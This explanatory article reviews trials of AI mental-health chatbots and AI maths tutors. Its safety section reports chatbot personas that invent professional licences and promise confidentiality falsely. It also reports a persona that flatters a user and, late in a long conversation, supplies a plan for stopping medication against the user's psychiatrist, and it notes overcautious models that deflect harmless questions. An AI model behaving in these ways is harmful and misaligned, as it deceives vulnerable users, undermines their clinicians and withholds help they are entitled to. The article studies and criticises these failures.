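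The researchers also monitored the conversations. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and they corrected 13 inappropriate replies, including some that gave medical advice. Users sent roughly 26,000 messages, so corrections were rare. But clinicians supervised the chatbot in this trial, and the results may not hold for an unsupervised app. Heinz says that no generative chatbot is ready to work in mental health on its own.

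### The Kai trial

A larger trial compared a chatbot with both human therapists and a waiting list. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 995 Israeli university students who reported psychological distress to three groups for 12 weeks in 2025: 336 to a chatbot called Kai, 331 to face-to-face group therapy and 328 to a waiting list. Kai runs inside a messaging app, offers exercises from CBT and related therapies, and remembers earlier conversations. According to Reichman University's *Therapy at your fingertips*, a human support team is on call around the clock, and the software alerts the team to signs of acute distress.

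The main measure of anxiety was the GAD-7, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 21 on which 10 or more counts as clinical anxiety. Kai's users did 2.17 points better than the group-therapy students and 2.15 points better than the waiting list. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) reports the raw averages, which change how to interpret those differences. This second paper appears to cover the same trial, though it counts 977 students.

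| Average score (higher is worse) | Kai | Group therapy | Waiting list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety at the start | 7.22 | 7.47 | 7.50 |
| Anxiety after 12 weeks | 6.31 | 8.65 | 8.66 |
| Anxiety three months later | 6.18 | 8.53 | 8.78 |
| Depression at the start | 7.64 | 8.15 | 7.91 |
| Depression after 12 weeks | 6.72 | 7.88 | 8.90 |
| Depression three months later | 6.52 | 8.04 | 8.75 |

Over the 12 weeks, anxiety fell by 0.91 points among Kai's users but rose by 1.18 points in group therapy and 1.16 on the waiting list. The gap between Kai and group therapy is therefore 2.09 points, and more than half of it comes from the rise among the group therapy students. Anxiety scores had a standard deviation (SD) of 4.86 at the start, so the gap is about 0.43 SD, but Kai's users improved by only about 0.2 SD.

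The comparison is still valid because participants were assigned to Kai at random. Kai's users would probably have become more anxious too if they had been on the waiting list, so Kai may have protected them. Dolan (2026), in *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*, quotes Shoshani as saying that the trial took place during prolonged national stress, and she told The Jerusalem Post that many participants had served long periods in the military reserves. A chatbot that stops anxiety from rising in those conditions may do less for people in calmer ones.

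The average also understates the change among the most anxious students, because most students began below the cut-off for clinical anxiety and had less room to improve. Among Kai users who started with clinical anxiety, 52 of 92 (57%) ended below the cut-off, compared with 10 of 96 (10%) in group therapy and 8 of 110 (7%) on the waiting list. A student whose score fell only from 10 to 9 would be counted in these figures, but the difference between the groups is too large to dismiss for that reason.

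Group therapy had no detectable effect on anxiety in this trial, which made it a less demanding comparison than usual. The trial's entry in the public registry ISRCTN, *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing* (2025), lists a group size of 20, so an equal share of a 90-minute session would be four and a half minutes per student. Kai's users spent an average of 82 minutes a week with the chatbot. Group therapy did reduce depression relative to the waiting list, and Kai's 0.65-point advantage over it on depression did not meet the study's threshold for significance. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress fell by similar amounts in all three groups.

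### Company ties and the Flourish trial

Shoshani is also chief psychologist at Kai.ai, the company behind the chatbot, so it is more important that outsiders can check how she and her colleagues ran the trial. Researchers register trials in advance so that readers can see whether the plan changed. The ISRCTN entry dates from 12 May 2025, two days after the first enrolment it records and six weeks after the start date in the journal abstract. It lists substance use as a primary outcome, but the abstract does not. These discrepancies don't undermine the anxiety result, but they are a reason to repeat the trial independently. The entry also describes a second experiment comparing Kai with individual counselling, which should be a harder test than the comparison with groups of 20.

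Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, randomly assigned 486 undergraduates at three US institutions to either the well-being app Flourish or a waiting list for six weeks. Cachia and Zhao work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and a third author, Julian De Freitas, advises it and owns shares. The other three authors, who recruited the students and collected the data, declared no conflicts of interest.

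Flourish is an app meant to keep people well rather than treat illness. Its chatbot, Sunnie, asks how the user feels, discusses it briefly and suggests something to do, such as complimenting a friend. By the sixth week, students with the app reported more positive feelings than those on the waiting list, by 0.33 SD. Loneliness fell in both groups but slightly faster among those with the app. The groups did not differ significantly in depression, anxiety or stress, which Cachia and colleagues attributed to light use and to participants not being especially unwell.

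The statistical evidence for most of the reported benefits is weak. If the app did nothing, differences this large would still appear by chance 2 to 5% of the time, and testing more than a dozen outcomes made such chance findings more likely. The researchers also acknowledge that, without an active comparison group, some of the benefit may have come from simply taking part.

### Comparisons with other chatbots and with people

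In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta (2026) tested whether a chatbot needs any therapeutic design, which a comparison with a waiting list cannot show. The study compared ChatGPT with ChatMind, a generative chatbot for solution-focused therapy, which concentrates on small steps towards a goal. Over three weeks, 44 adults were to complete nine ChatMind sessions, and 60 were to have nine conversations with ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them. Another 43 only filled in questionnaires.

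Compared with the questionnaire group, depression on one standard scale fell by 0.47 SD with ChatMind and 0.44 SD with ChatGPT. Neither chatbot significantly improved depression on a second scale, anxiety or well-being. ChatMind did not significantly outperform ChatGPT on any measure, but the trial could easily have missed a modest advantage, because Kuta had calculated the minimum group size for detecting a very large effect of 1.24 SD. Only 39% of the ChatMind group completed every session, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group, which might also have hidden an advantage.

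A smaller pilot, *GenAI-DBT* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026), produced a similar result. It taught 45 students mindfulness skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, a treatment for people who struggle to manage strong emotions. All the students received the same lessons on web pages. One group had only the pages, a second also had a general-purpose chatbot, and a third had a chatbot that also set personalized exercises and gave feedback. After 30 days, the groups did not differ significantly in mindfulness or in managing emotions. Students with the structured chatbot kept up the recommended practice in 71% of weeks, compared with 42% for those with the general-purpose one. Kuta's finding on completion was the reverse, so structure may help people persist with some products and discourage them with others.

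People may also respond to the idea of an AI therapist rather than to what it writes. *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this in a study of 90 anxious young adults in China. Thirty chatted with a CBT chatbot, 30 chatted with trained psychology and psychiatry undergraduates after being deceived into believing they were an AI, and 30 received no treatment. After four weeks, neither treatment had reduced anxiety significantly more than no treatment. Participants rated the undergraduates as more helpful than the chatbot, and knowing that a person was listening can't explain the difference.

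The chatbot in that trial ran on GPT-3.5, an old model by 2026, and participants could use it only at scheduled times. Shoshani attributes Kai's effect on anxiety to people being able to use it when anxiety rises, such as late at night or just before a difficult conversation. The two results fit her explanation, but the trials differed in too many other ways to confirm it.

*Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention* reports on a London trial that recruited 76 patients through the National Health Service rather than through advertisements. All were waiting for talking therapy, and about two-thirds received the chatbot Wysa. Over 12 weeks, depression scores changed by an average of 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it. Without the comparison group, the change among Wysa's users would have looked like a benefit of the chatbot. Thirty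 of the 76 patients dropped out, so the trial can't rule out a benefit.

### Pooled results from many trials

Reviewers combine trials to get a more reliable estimate than any single trial can give. In the table, effects are in standard deviations (SDs), and positive numbers mean fewer symptoms than in the comparison group. The first row comes from *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026). The other rows come from earlier reviews that Tieu and colleagues summarize.

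| Review | Chatbots | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues: 10 trials with adults | 8 scripted, 2 generative | 0.40 | 0.03 (not significant) |
| 15 trials with people aged 12–25 | 12 scripted, 3 AI-driven | 0.61 | 0.06 (not significant) |
| 32 trials, mostly with adults, found by May 2022 | All older than ChatGPT | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 11 trials with adults, 2007–2017 | All older than ChatGPT | 0.54 | – |

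The evidence comes mainly from scripted chatbots and suggests a small to moderate benefit for depression. In the original Woebot trial, *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017), 70 students received either Woebot or an e-book for two weeks. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* puts Woebot's advantage at about 0.44 SD for depression, with no significant difference for anxiety.

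No comparable pooled figure exists for generative chatbots alone. The ten trials that Yuan and colleagues combined do not include those of Therabot or Kai. Results vary widely across individual trials comparing generative chatbots with no treatment. Neither Flourish nor Huang's chatbot had a detectable effect on symptoms, while ChatMind's effect on depression and Kai's on anxiety were nearly half an SD. Therabot's effects on depression and anxiety were larger, at roughly 0.8 to 0.9 SD. These exceed every pooled estimate in the table but come from a single trial. Generative chatbots may well be better, but no trial has yet compared the two kinds on symptoms with enough people to tell.

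Lasting benefit is harder to establish. In the review of 32 trials, effects were no longer statistically significant in the long term. Kai's advantage in reducing anxiety remained three months after the course ended. Therabot's later measurement is weaker evidence about whether benefits last, because users could keep using the app until it was taken.

### Does a bond with the chatbot help?

Therapeutic alliance is the trust and collaboration between a therapist and a client, including their agreement on goals. Clinicians consider it essential to successful therapy. Therabot's users rated their alliance with it at an average of 3.59 out of 5, similar to ratings in ordinary outpatient therapy.

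A high therapeutic alliance score is poor evidence of skilled therapy, because people can feel understood by a simple program almost at once, as they did with ELIZA in the 1960s. In *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)*, Beatty, Malik and colleagues (2022) found an average alliance score of 3.64 among 1,205 users of Wysa, which then relied on scripted replies. The users had installed it no more than five days earlier.

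In a two-week trial, 81 adults used a generative version of the Woebot chatbot and 79 used a scripted one, without being told which they had. Users confirmed 98% of the time that the generative version had understood their problem, compared with 69% for the scripted one. Yet both groups rated their bond with Woebot at 3.9 out of 5 and were about equally satisfied. The trial did not test whether either version relieved symptoms, and the generative version was not cleared as a medical device.

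In the Kai trial, students who felt a stronger alliance with the chatbot used it more, and those who used it more improved more. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports that students whose alliance rating was 1 SD higher used Kai about 0.31 SD more, and that each extra SD of use went with 0.58 SD more improvement. Multiplying the two gives an indirect link between alliance and improvement of 0.18 SD. The journal abstract links the 0.58 to alliance rather than use, but the published indirect figure is also 0.18, which fits ReachMD's version.

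None of this proves that the bond made anyone better. The researchers randomized which students used Kai, but not how strongly they bonded with it. Students rated the alliance at the end of the 12 weeks, when those who felt better may have rated it more highly because they had improved. Improvement could also have encouraged students to keep using Kai, and the most motivated students may have both written more and recovered faster for other reasons. A direct test would randomly assign people to a warmer or cooler version of the same chatbot and compare their symptoms.

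The link between heavy use and improvement also needs careful interpretation because lonelier students used Kai more. The loneliest wrote about 2,490 words a week, twice as many as the least lonely, and their anxiety improved more. Shoshani and colleagues found that the amount of use statistically accounted for the difference in improvement, although they had not planned this analysis in advance. Dolan adds that students who used Kai became less likely to say they would seek conventional therapy. Some may no longer have needed it, while others may have been putting off treatment that would have helped them more.

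### Whose symptoms, and who measured them

In these trials people rated their own symptoms, usually knowing whether they had received treatment. Someone who has used an app for weeks may want to report that it worked, and someone on a waiting list may feel worse because they are waiting. The registry entry for Kai says the outcome assessor did not know who was in which group, but the students assessed their own outcomes by filling in questionnaires.

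Dropout adds to the uncertainty. About 35% of each group in the Kai trial missed the three-month follow-up, according to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*. The similar dropout rates are reassuring, but the results could still be biased. If Kai's users left because it wasn't helping, while people on the waiting list left because they had recovered, the remaining students would make Kai look better than it was.

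The trials also excluded many of the people most at risk. Kai's researchers excluded students with active suicidal thoughts, psychosis or bipolar disorder, and anyone already receiving psychotherapy or psychiatric medication. Kuta excluded people in psychiatric treatment, and Ye and colleagues excluded students with moderately severe depression or any suicidal thoughts. These rules protect participants, but they mean the findings apply mainly to people with milder problems. The average student in the Kai trial started with mild symptoms. The Therabot trial did enrol people with diagnosed disorders, and had staff ready to step in when a conversation turned dangerous.

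## What goes wrong when a chatbot plays therapist?

Clinicians or support staff oversaw the chatbots in the Therabot and Kai trials. But anyone with an account can write a therapist persona on Meta's AI Studio or on Character.AI, a platform for chatting with user-created characters. These personas often claim qualifications they cannot have and promise privacy that the company does not offer. Some also abandon sound advice when a user keeps pushing. It is much less clear how much this harms users, because researchers have mostly scored chatbots' replies rather than tracked what happens to the people who read them.

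### False credentials

In 404 Media's *Instagram's AI Chatbots Lie About Being Licensed Therapists*, a reporter told an AI Studio persona on Instagram that they were severely depressed and asked if it was a licensed therapist. The chatbot replied that it was a licensed psychologist with a doctorate and over ten years of experience. It gave a made-up licence number and offered to help the reporter verify it. Most of the therapy personas the reporter questioned over several weeks produced similar credentials.

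In *No license required*, a report for two American consumer groups, Hengesbach and Winters (2026) tested five of the most popular therapist and psychiatrist personas on Character.AI, each with between 1.3 and 7.3 million interactions. Their public descriptions presented one as a licensed therapist and another as a psychiatrist trained to diagnose and treat. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* describes another Character.AI persona, "Licensed CBT Therapist", that has reportedly hosted nearly 20 million chats.

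A persona can claim a professional licence even if its creator never mentioned one. An investigator for the state of Pennsylvania searched Character.AI for "psychiatry" and found a large number of characters, according to WHYY's *Pennsylvania sues AI company*. One, called Emilie, had the description "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient" (Michigan Public, 2026). Emilie claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania. When asked if it could do an assessment for antidepressants, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor", as quoted in Engadget's *Pennsylvania is suing Character.AI over chatbots that pretend to be licensed doctors*.

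The false claim arises because the description sets up a conversation between a psychiatrist and a patient, which the model then continues. If the patient asks whether the doctor is licensed, the likely answer is yes, followed by a license number if the patient asks for one. The model invents these details just as it would invent a childhood for a fictional detective. An honest description doesn't reliably prevent such inventions. One of the five personas, described as a "virtual therapist", told the user that it too had once been on a medication that didn't suit it.

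Character.AI forbids characters that give medical advice, but Hengesbach and Winters found them easily. When a user opens a chat with a therapist character, the company displays a warning that the character is not a licensed professional, but this disappears once the user starts typing. A second warning, to treat everything the character says as fiction, stays below the text box.

That defence works for someone writing a drama about a psychiatrist. It is much weaker when a user describes her own depression and asks whether the therapist is qualified, because she is asking a real question and the chatbot answers in character. In May 2026 Pennsylvania's Shapiro Administration announced a lawsuit against the company under a law that forbids anyone without a licence from posing as a licensed medical professional. The state asked the court to stop the practice immediately.

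### How good advice wears away

Hengesbach and Winters also examined how the five personas treated a dissatisfied patient. One researcher had a single conversation of roughly 100 to 200 messages with each persona. The researcher always played the same fictional adult with anxiety and depression, whose psychiatrist had recently changed their antidepressant.

At the 48th message, the user suggested stopping their medication, and one therapist persona asked about side effects and whether the doctor knew. Fifteen messages later, it praised the user's bravery. Around the 97th message, it supplied a schedule for reducing the dose. When the user then said their psychiatrist thought the drug was helping, it replied, "Forget the professional advice for a moment." The psychiatrist persona gave a firmer warning at first and kept to it for longer, but it also eventually offered a plan for coming off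 the drug. The other three personas did not offer such a plan, though all five flattered the user or agreed with complaints about the medication or the psychiatrist.

By the 100th message, the model is continuing a text in which a sympathetic therapist has agreed dozens of times that the drug is dulling the user's life, so another agreement fits better than a sudden objection. Hengesbach and Winters quote a researcher at the AI company Anthropic who gave much the same explanation. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

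The test shows that this can happen, but not how often, because each persona had only one conversation. The user also became more determined as the conversation went on, so the results cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of pressure. The researcher did not try the same conversation on the underlying model without a persona, so it is unclear how much the therapist role contributed.

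### Written cases

Most safety tests are shorter and more standardized. Researchers write a vignette, which is a short case description or a message from an imaginary patient, and send it to several chatbots. They compare the replies with what a clinician would consider appropriate.

*Toward a Living Meta-Framework* summarizes a study by Moore and colleagues in which widely used models responded inappropriately to about one in five clinically sensitive prompts and did worst on delusions. Licensed therapists who saw the same material responded appropriately 93% of the time. The models also expressed stigma, most strongly towards people with alcohol dependence or schizophrenia, and newer and larger models were not consistently better.

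In another test, Yeung and colleagues used scripted conversations in which simulated users expressed increasingly delusional thoughts. The chatbots were more likely to reinforce a delusion when the user only hinted at it, a weakness that also matters in real conversations. A man who writes that a newsreader is sending him secret messages is easy to recognize as unwell, but if he only asks for help finding patterns in last night's broadcast, a chatbot may help him look for them.

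Suicide risk poses a similar problem. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* found that chatbots generally agreed with clinicians when risk was very low or very high, but failed in between. One study in the review asked each of three chatbots 30 questions about suicide, repeating each question 100 times. Experts had sorted the questions by how dangerous a direct answer could be. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk questions directly, and all three chatbots declined the very-high-risk ones.

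*Beyond Simulations* repeated the 30 questions with newer OpenAI models. On the five high-risk questions, the second-highest risk level, GPT-5 answered directly 34% of the time, GPT-5.1 79% and GPT-5.2 56%. An update can therefore make a model more likely to answer directly, and the next can partly reverse the change. On the six very-high-risk questions, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 almost never answered directly. GPT-5.1 did so 14% of the time, almost entirely because of one question, which it answered directly in 81% of attempts.

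The study also tested Ash, a therapy chatbot, and appears to come from Ash's maker. Ash never answered a high-risk question directly, which looks safer, but it gave no direct answers to 20 of the 30 questions overall, and at least nine of those must have been in the lower-risk categories. Someone who asks a harmless factual question and gets a deflection may stop asking. GPT-4o was overcautious in a different way in a study of cases involving military veterans, where it recommended hospital for every case, regardless of how acute the risk was.

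Training a general-purpose chatbot to be more cautious and agreeable may make it a worse therapist. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) argues that such training conflicts with the structured and sometimes uncomfortable work that effective therapies require. Suppose a woman with a fear of contamination asks whether a door handle is clean. A therapist might encourage her to touch it and wait for the fear to fade. A chatbot trained to comfort people would probably reassure her, which would feel kind but help keep the fear going.

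### Simulated patients

A single message cannot show how a conversation develops, so some researchers have a second language model play the patient. *TherapyGym* (2026) also favours this method because it spares real patients from repeated exposure to poor chatbots. Its simulated patients start from a written account of their beliefs and problems, in the form cognitive behavioural therapists use.

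*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) applies a similar design to suicide risk. The researchers generated 90 conversations between general-purpose chatbots and simulated users. Each user had one of four levels of risk, from none to immediate, and some were more open about it than others. Three clinicians rated every conversation without knowing which chatbot was in it. A language model then rated the same conversations using the same instructions, so the researchers could check whether it could replace clinicians in larger tests.

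The conversations in *TherapyGym* lasted ten turns, and those in the suicide study no more than 20. Tests that short would have missed the persona that supplied a dose schedule at around the 97th message. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) proposes a more realistic test, in which simulated patients return for several sessions and become more or less hopeless depending on what the chatbot writes. It also points out that although medical schools have long used actors as patients, no study has shown that performance with such patients predicts whether a treatment will harm real ones.

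Average scores can also hide the most serious failures. One benchmark of five general-purpose models found that harmful replies to people in crisis were rare, but more common for some models and kinds of crisis than for others. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of its roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, have conversations that explicitly indicate suicidal planning or intent. If one in a thousand of them received a harmful reply, that would be 1,200 people a week.

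### How much harm have researchers measured?

Very little goes wrong when a chatbot plays therapist, according to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026). A scoping review maps what researchers have studied without trying to calculate an overall effect. This one started with 3,137 articles and kept 119.

| Subject | Articles | Main evidence |
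|---|---|---|
| Potential harms in general | 32 | All conceptual |
| Use for mental health support | 29 | 18 tests using written cases or benchmarks |
| Overreliance on chatbots for mental work | 15 | Mixed, including 3 experiments |
| Dependence on chatbots | 36 | 19 studies of correlations at a single point in time |
| Delusions linked to chatbot use | 7 | 6 conceptual, 1 benchmark |

At least 40 of the articles, a third of the total, are conceptual and propose ways that chatbots might harm people without testing whether those harms occur. Of the 29 articles on mental health support, only two examined conversations between patients and chatbots. Diel and colleagues conclude that nobody has established whether inappropriate replies worsen users' mental health. Some users may follow bad advice, while others notice that it is bad and ignore it. The one survey in this group suggested that regular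 users seldom encounter harmful content.

Vignettes could also make chatbots look better or worse than they are. Each test usually starts a new chat, whereas a real user may have months of history that changes the replies. The researcher's wording may be clearer or stranger than what a patient would type.

The review covers only harms, so it cannot show whether they outweigh the benefits. The reviewers agreed only moderately on which articles to include, mostly because conceptual articles were hard to judge, which makes the one-third figure approximate. But a separate review, *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* (Leung, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), found a similar shortage of evidence from real use. Of its 66 studies of general-purpose models performing clinical tasks, 37 used vignettes or simulations, and only seven collected data as people used the models.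 The review concluded that the evidence does not support routine use without supervision.

### Why good trial results do not carry over

The Therabot and Kai trials tested whole services, including human supervision and rules about who could take part. A Character.AI persona sounds similar, but nobody supervises it and anyone who opens the chat can use it. Its creator may have written two sentences to define it and never looked at it again.

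Trials of this size are also too small to rule out rare but serious harm. Even if none of Therabot's 106 users had been seriously harmed, the true rate could have been as high as about 3%, by the standard rule of dividing three by the number of people. An average improvement in symptoms also doesn't show what happens to the one person in several hundred who arrives in crisis.

### Confidentiality

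A human therapist has a legal and ethical duty to keep what clients say private. When Hengesbach and Winters asked the five Character.AI personas whether they would share the conversation, all five promised confidentiality. One wrote, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me. That's a promise." The psychiatrist persona added the usual clinical exception for when someone is at risk of harm, which made its promise sound more authentic.

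A chatbot character cannot keep a promise of confidentiality, because the company running it stores the conversation and decides what to do with it. Character.AI's terms gave the company the right to distribute and commercialize what users wrote. HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of medical records, does not automatically apply to chatbots, even those marketed for mental health. Such a promise may lead people to reveal things they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

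The promise began to matter in practice in October 2026, when the company behind Character.AI filed for bankruptcy and put its assets up for sale. The Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies quoted one of the personas' assurances to the court and called the company's privacy policy "ambiguous" (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*). The company argued that the policy already allowed it to transfer user data (*Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats*, 2026).

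Forty-two attorneys general opposed Character.AI's bankruptcy sale, saying the data included chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million belonging to minors (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). The court has since ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale of user data (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale*). On 2 December, the company announced that Smirks and Pangs, an investment vehicle, had won the platform with a bid of over $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). A hearing on 7 and 8 December will decide whether the sale goes through (Faisal, 2026, *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*).

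### What about people who have no therapist?

Defenders of AI therapy can reply that many people would otherwise get no help. Nearly half the world's population lives in countries with fewer than one psychiatrist per 100,000 people, according to *Between Help and Harm*, and sub-Saharan Africa has fewer than one per 500,000. Hengesbach and Winters cite an estimate of 1,600 Americans with anxiety or depression for every available provider. They also acknowledge a study in which users of general-purpose chatbots reported better relationships and progress in recovering from trauma and loss.

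This is a good argument for offering people a chatbot, especially for milder problems, where trials have found some benefit. It doesn't justify false credentials or promises of secrecy, since a chatbot can listen at three in the morning without either. It also doesn't apply to users who already have a doctor, like the fictional patient whom two personas helped to stop taking medication.

Patients' accounts are mixed. Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, questioned 812 adults with diagnosed disorders at a psychotherapy clinic in Germany. About 30% had consulted a chatbot about their mental health. They generally rated the experience positively, and said they used chatbots for psychological support, help with a specific disorder, information and everyday tasks. Of the 197 who answered a question about personal crises,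 121 had used a chatbot during one, and 82 of those 121 (68%) had not found it helpful.

Patients decided for themselves what counted as a crisis, so the figure covers more than suicidal emergencies. The sample also included only people who had reached a clinic, so it would miss those who never sought treatment because a chatbot had helped them enough, and those who couldn't get an appointment.

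## Do AI tutors help students learn?

In most of the larger trials, students with an AI tutor have learned at least as much as students without one. But a chatbot that just gives answers can leave students worse at a subject than if they had never used it. This harm is easy to miss during practice, because both kinds of chatbot help students get more problems right.

### Coaching and answering

Suppose a student is solving 3(x + 4) = 27. She multiplies the x by 3 but forgets to multiply the 4, so she writes 3x + 4 = 27 and gets x = 23/3. She asks a chatbot what went wrong.

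A chatbot that simply gives the answer would change her line to 3x + 12 = 27, subtract 12 from both sides, divide by 3 and get x = 5. The working is correct, but she can copy it without understanding her mistake.

Maya, the invented algebra tutor, has instructions to give hints first. Maya might ask the student to put x = 1 into both 3(x + 4) and 3x + 4. The student gets 15 from the first and 7 from the second, so they can't be the same expression. Maya then asks what the 3 outside the bracket multiplies. The student corrects her mistake, gets x = 5, and tries 2(x + 5) = 16 without help.

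To get this behaviour, the operator needs to give the model information as well as instructions. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google's LearnLM team and Eedi prompted LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, to take a Socratic approach, asking questions until the student found the mistake. They also gave it the problem, the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind it. Eedi, a British maths platform, can supply that explanation because it has matched every wrong option in its multiple-choice questions to a particular misconception. An answer of 23/3, for example, would suggest that the student had multiplied only the first term.

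A chatbot told to act as a tutor does not necessarily coach students. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. Over four 90-minute maths sessions, one group practised with textbooks and notes. A second group also had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, although it had instructions to act as a maths tutor, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. A third had GPT Tutor, which used guidance from teachers and gave hints instead of answers.

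During practice, students with GPT Base solved 48% more problems correctly than those without AI, and students with GPT Tutor solved 127% more. Everyone then took a test without AI. The GPT Base students scored 17% lower than those who had practiced without AI. The GPT Tutor students matched the group without AI, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*.

So the safeguards prevented the harm but didn't produce a benefit. Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor withheld answers and had the teachers' guidance, and we can't tell from the trial which of these protected the students. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4, an old model by 2026. Newer models make fewer mistakes in school maths, but students can copy their answers just as easily.

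### When students ignore the tutor

Even a good AI tutor can't help students who don't talk to it. Khanmigo, the AI tutor on Khan Academy, a non-profit site with free lessons and exercises, asks guiding questions instead of giving answers. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, tested it over two school years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. In each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades. Students in those grades who were behind in maths used Khan Academy with Khanmigo during their daily remedial sessions. The other grades continued their usual remedial teaching, with small-group lessons, worksheets and practice software without a chatbot.

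Over a school year, students in the Khanmigo grades gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations (SD) more than the others. Some left the remedial sessions as they improved, and Oreopoulos and Low estimate the effect of a full year of participation at 0.14 SD. Human tutoring has an average effect of about 0.3 SD, but intensive programmes often cost several thousand dollars per student per year, compared with roughly $15 for this one.

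Khan Academy's exercises may account for the whole gain. Students in grades with Khanmigo practised on the site for about 30 extra minutes a week, and earlier research on Khan Academy without Khanmigo implies a similar improvement from that much practice. No group in Tennessee was randomly assigned to Khan Academy without the tutor, so this comparison is weaker than the rest of the trial, and Khanmigo could still have contributed to the gain.

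Khanmigo probably contributed little, judging by how students used it in the second year. Although 96% messaged it at least once, the median student sent nothing on two-thirds of practice days and messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Khan Academy's leaders have acknowledged that Khanmigo was "a non-event" for most students, who often struggled to work out what to ask. In 2026 they redesigned it to start automatically during practice.

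Another experiment in the same district separated the effect of the AI from that of the practice software. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) gave more than 6,000 middle-school students a maths platform either with or without AI help. After a mistake, students with the AI were more likely to get their next attempt right. On a test a week later, the most encouraging results came from students who had the AI and had to get three answers in a row right before moving on. Even their gain was only marginally significant and was concentrated on material they had practised.

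A human helper does not necessarily solve the problem of low use. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI reading tutor for younger children in two school districts. Nearly half of the children assigned to work alone never used it, even though they had scheduled time. Other children had a human helper, who encouraged them but did not teach reading. The provider recommended 30 minutes of use a week, but the helpers raised average use by only one to four minutes, and reading scores did not improve. Among the children working alone, stronger students were more likely to use the tutor, so simply making such a tool available could widen the gap between them and their classmates.

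### A chatbot inside a teacher's lesson

Students used AI much more when it was a main activity in the lesson. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI, 2026) reports a trial with 1,763 students in 48 maths classes in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, teachers in half the classes were to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature in two of their four weekly lessons. The teacher introduced the topic and wrote starting prompts, pairs of students worked with Gemini, and the class then discussed what they had learned.

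About 69% of students in the Gemini classes reached the intended 12 hours of use. Gemini mostly coached students, with guiding questions in 76.4% of its messages and direct solutions in 2.1%. At the end, the Gemini classes scored 0.258 standard deviations higher than classes with standard lessons, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true effect could be very small or nearly twice the estimate.

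The trial tested AI together with paired work, class discussion and lesson planning, and the researchers describe the teachers' role as essential. Teachers in both groups had the same training, so training alone is less likely to explain the gain. Google was testing its own product, but an outside firm wrote and administered the tests.

Students who started out stronger gained more. The estimated effect rose by 0.195 SD for each extra SD of initial ability, which implies a gain of about 0.45 SD for a student 1 SD above average and 0.06 SD for a student 1 SD below. The researchers suspect that low motivation and poor reading and digital skills held weaker students back. If so, a better AI model alone may not help those students much.

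### Comparisons with human tutors

The LearnLM trial compared an AI tutor with human tutors on Eedi's platform. It involved 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five British schools in May and June 2025. When students got the first question on a topic wrong, some received a written hint and others a text chat. The platform randomly assigned each chat to either a human tutor working alone or LearnLM, whose every message a human tutor checked before it was sent.

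| Success rate | Written hint | Human tutor | Supervised LearnLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any further question on the same topic, including the second attempt | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

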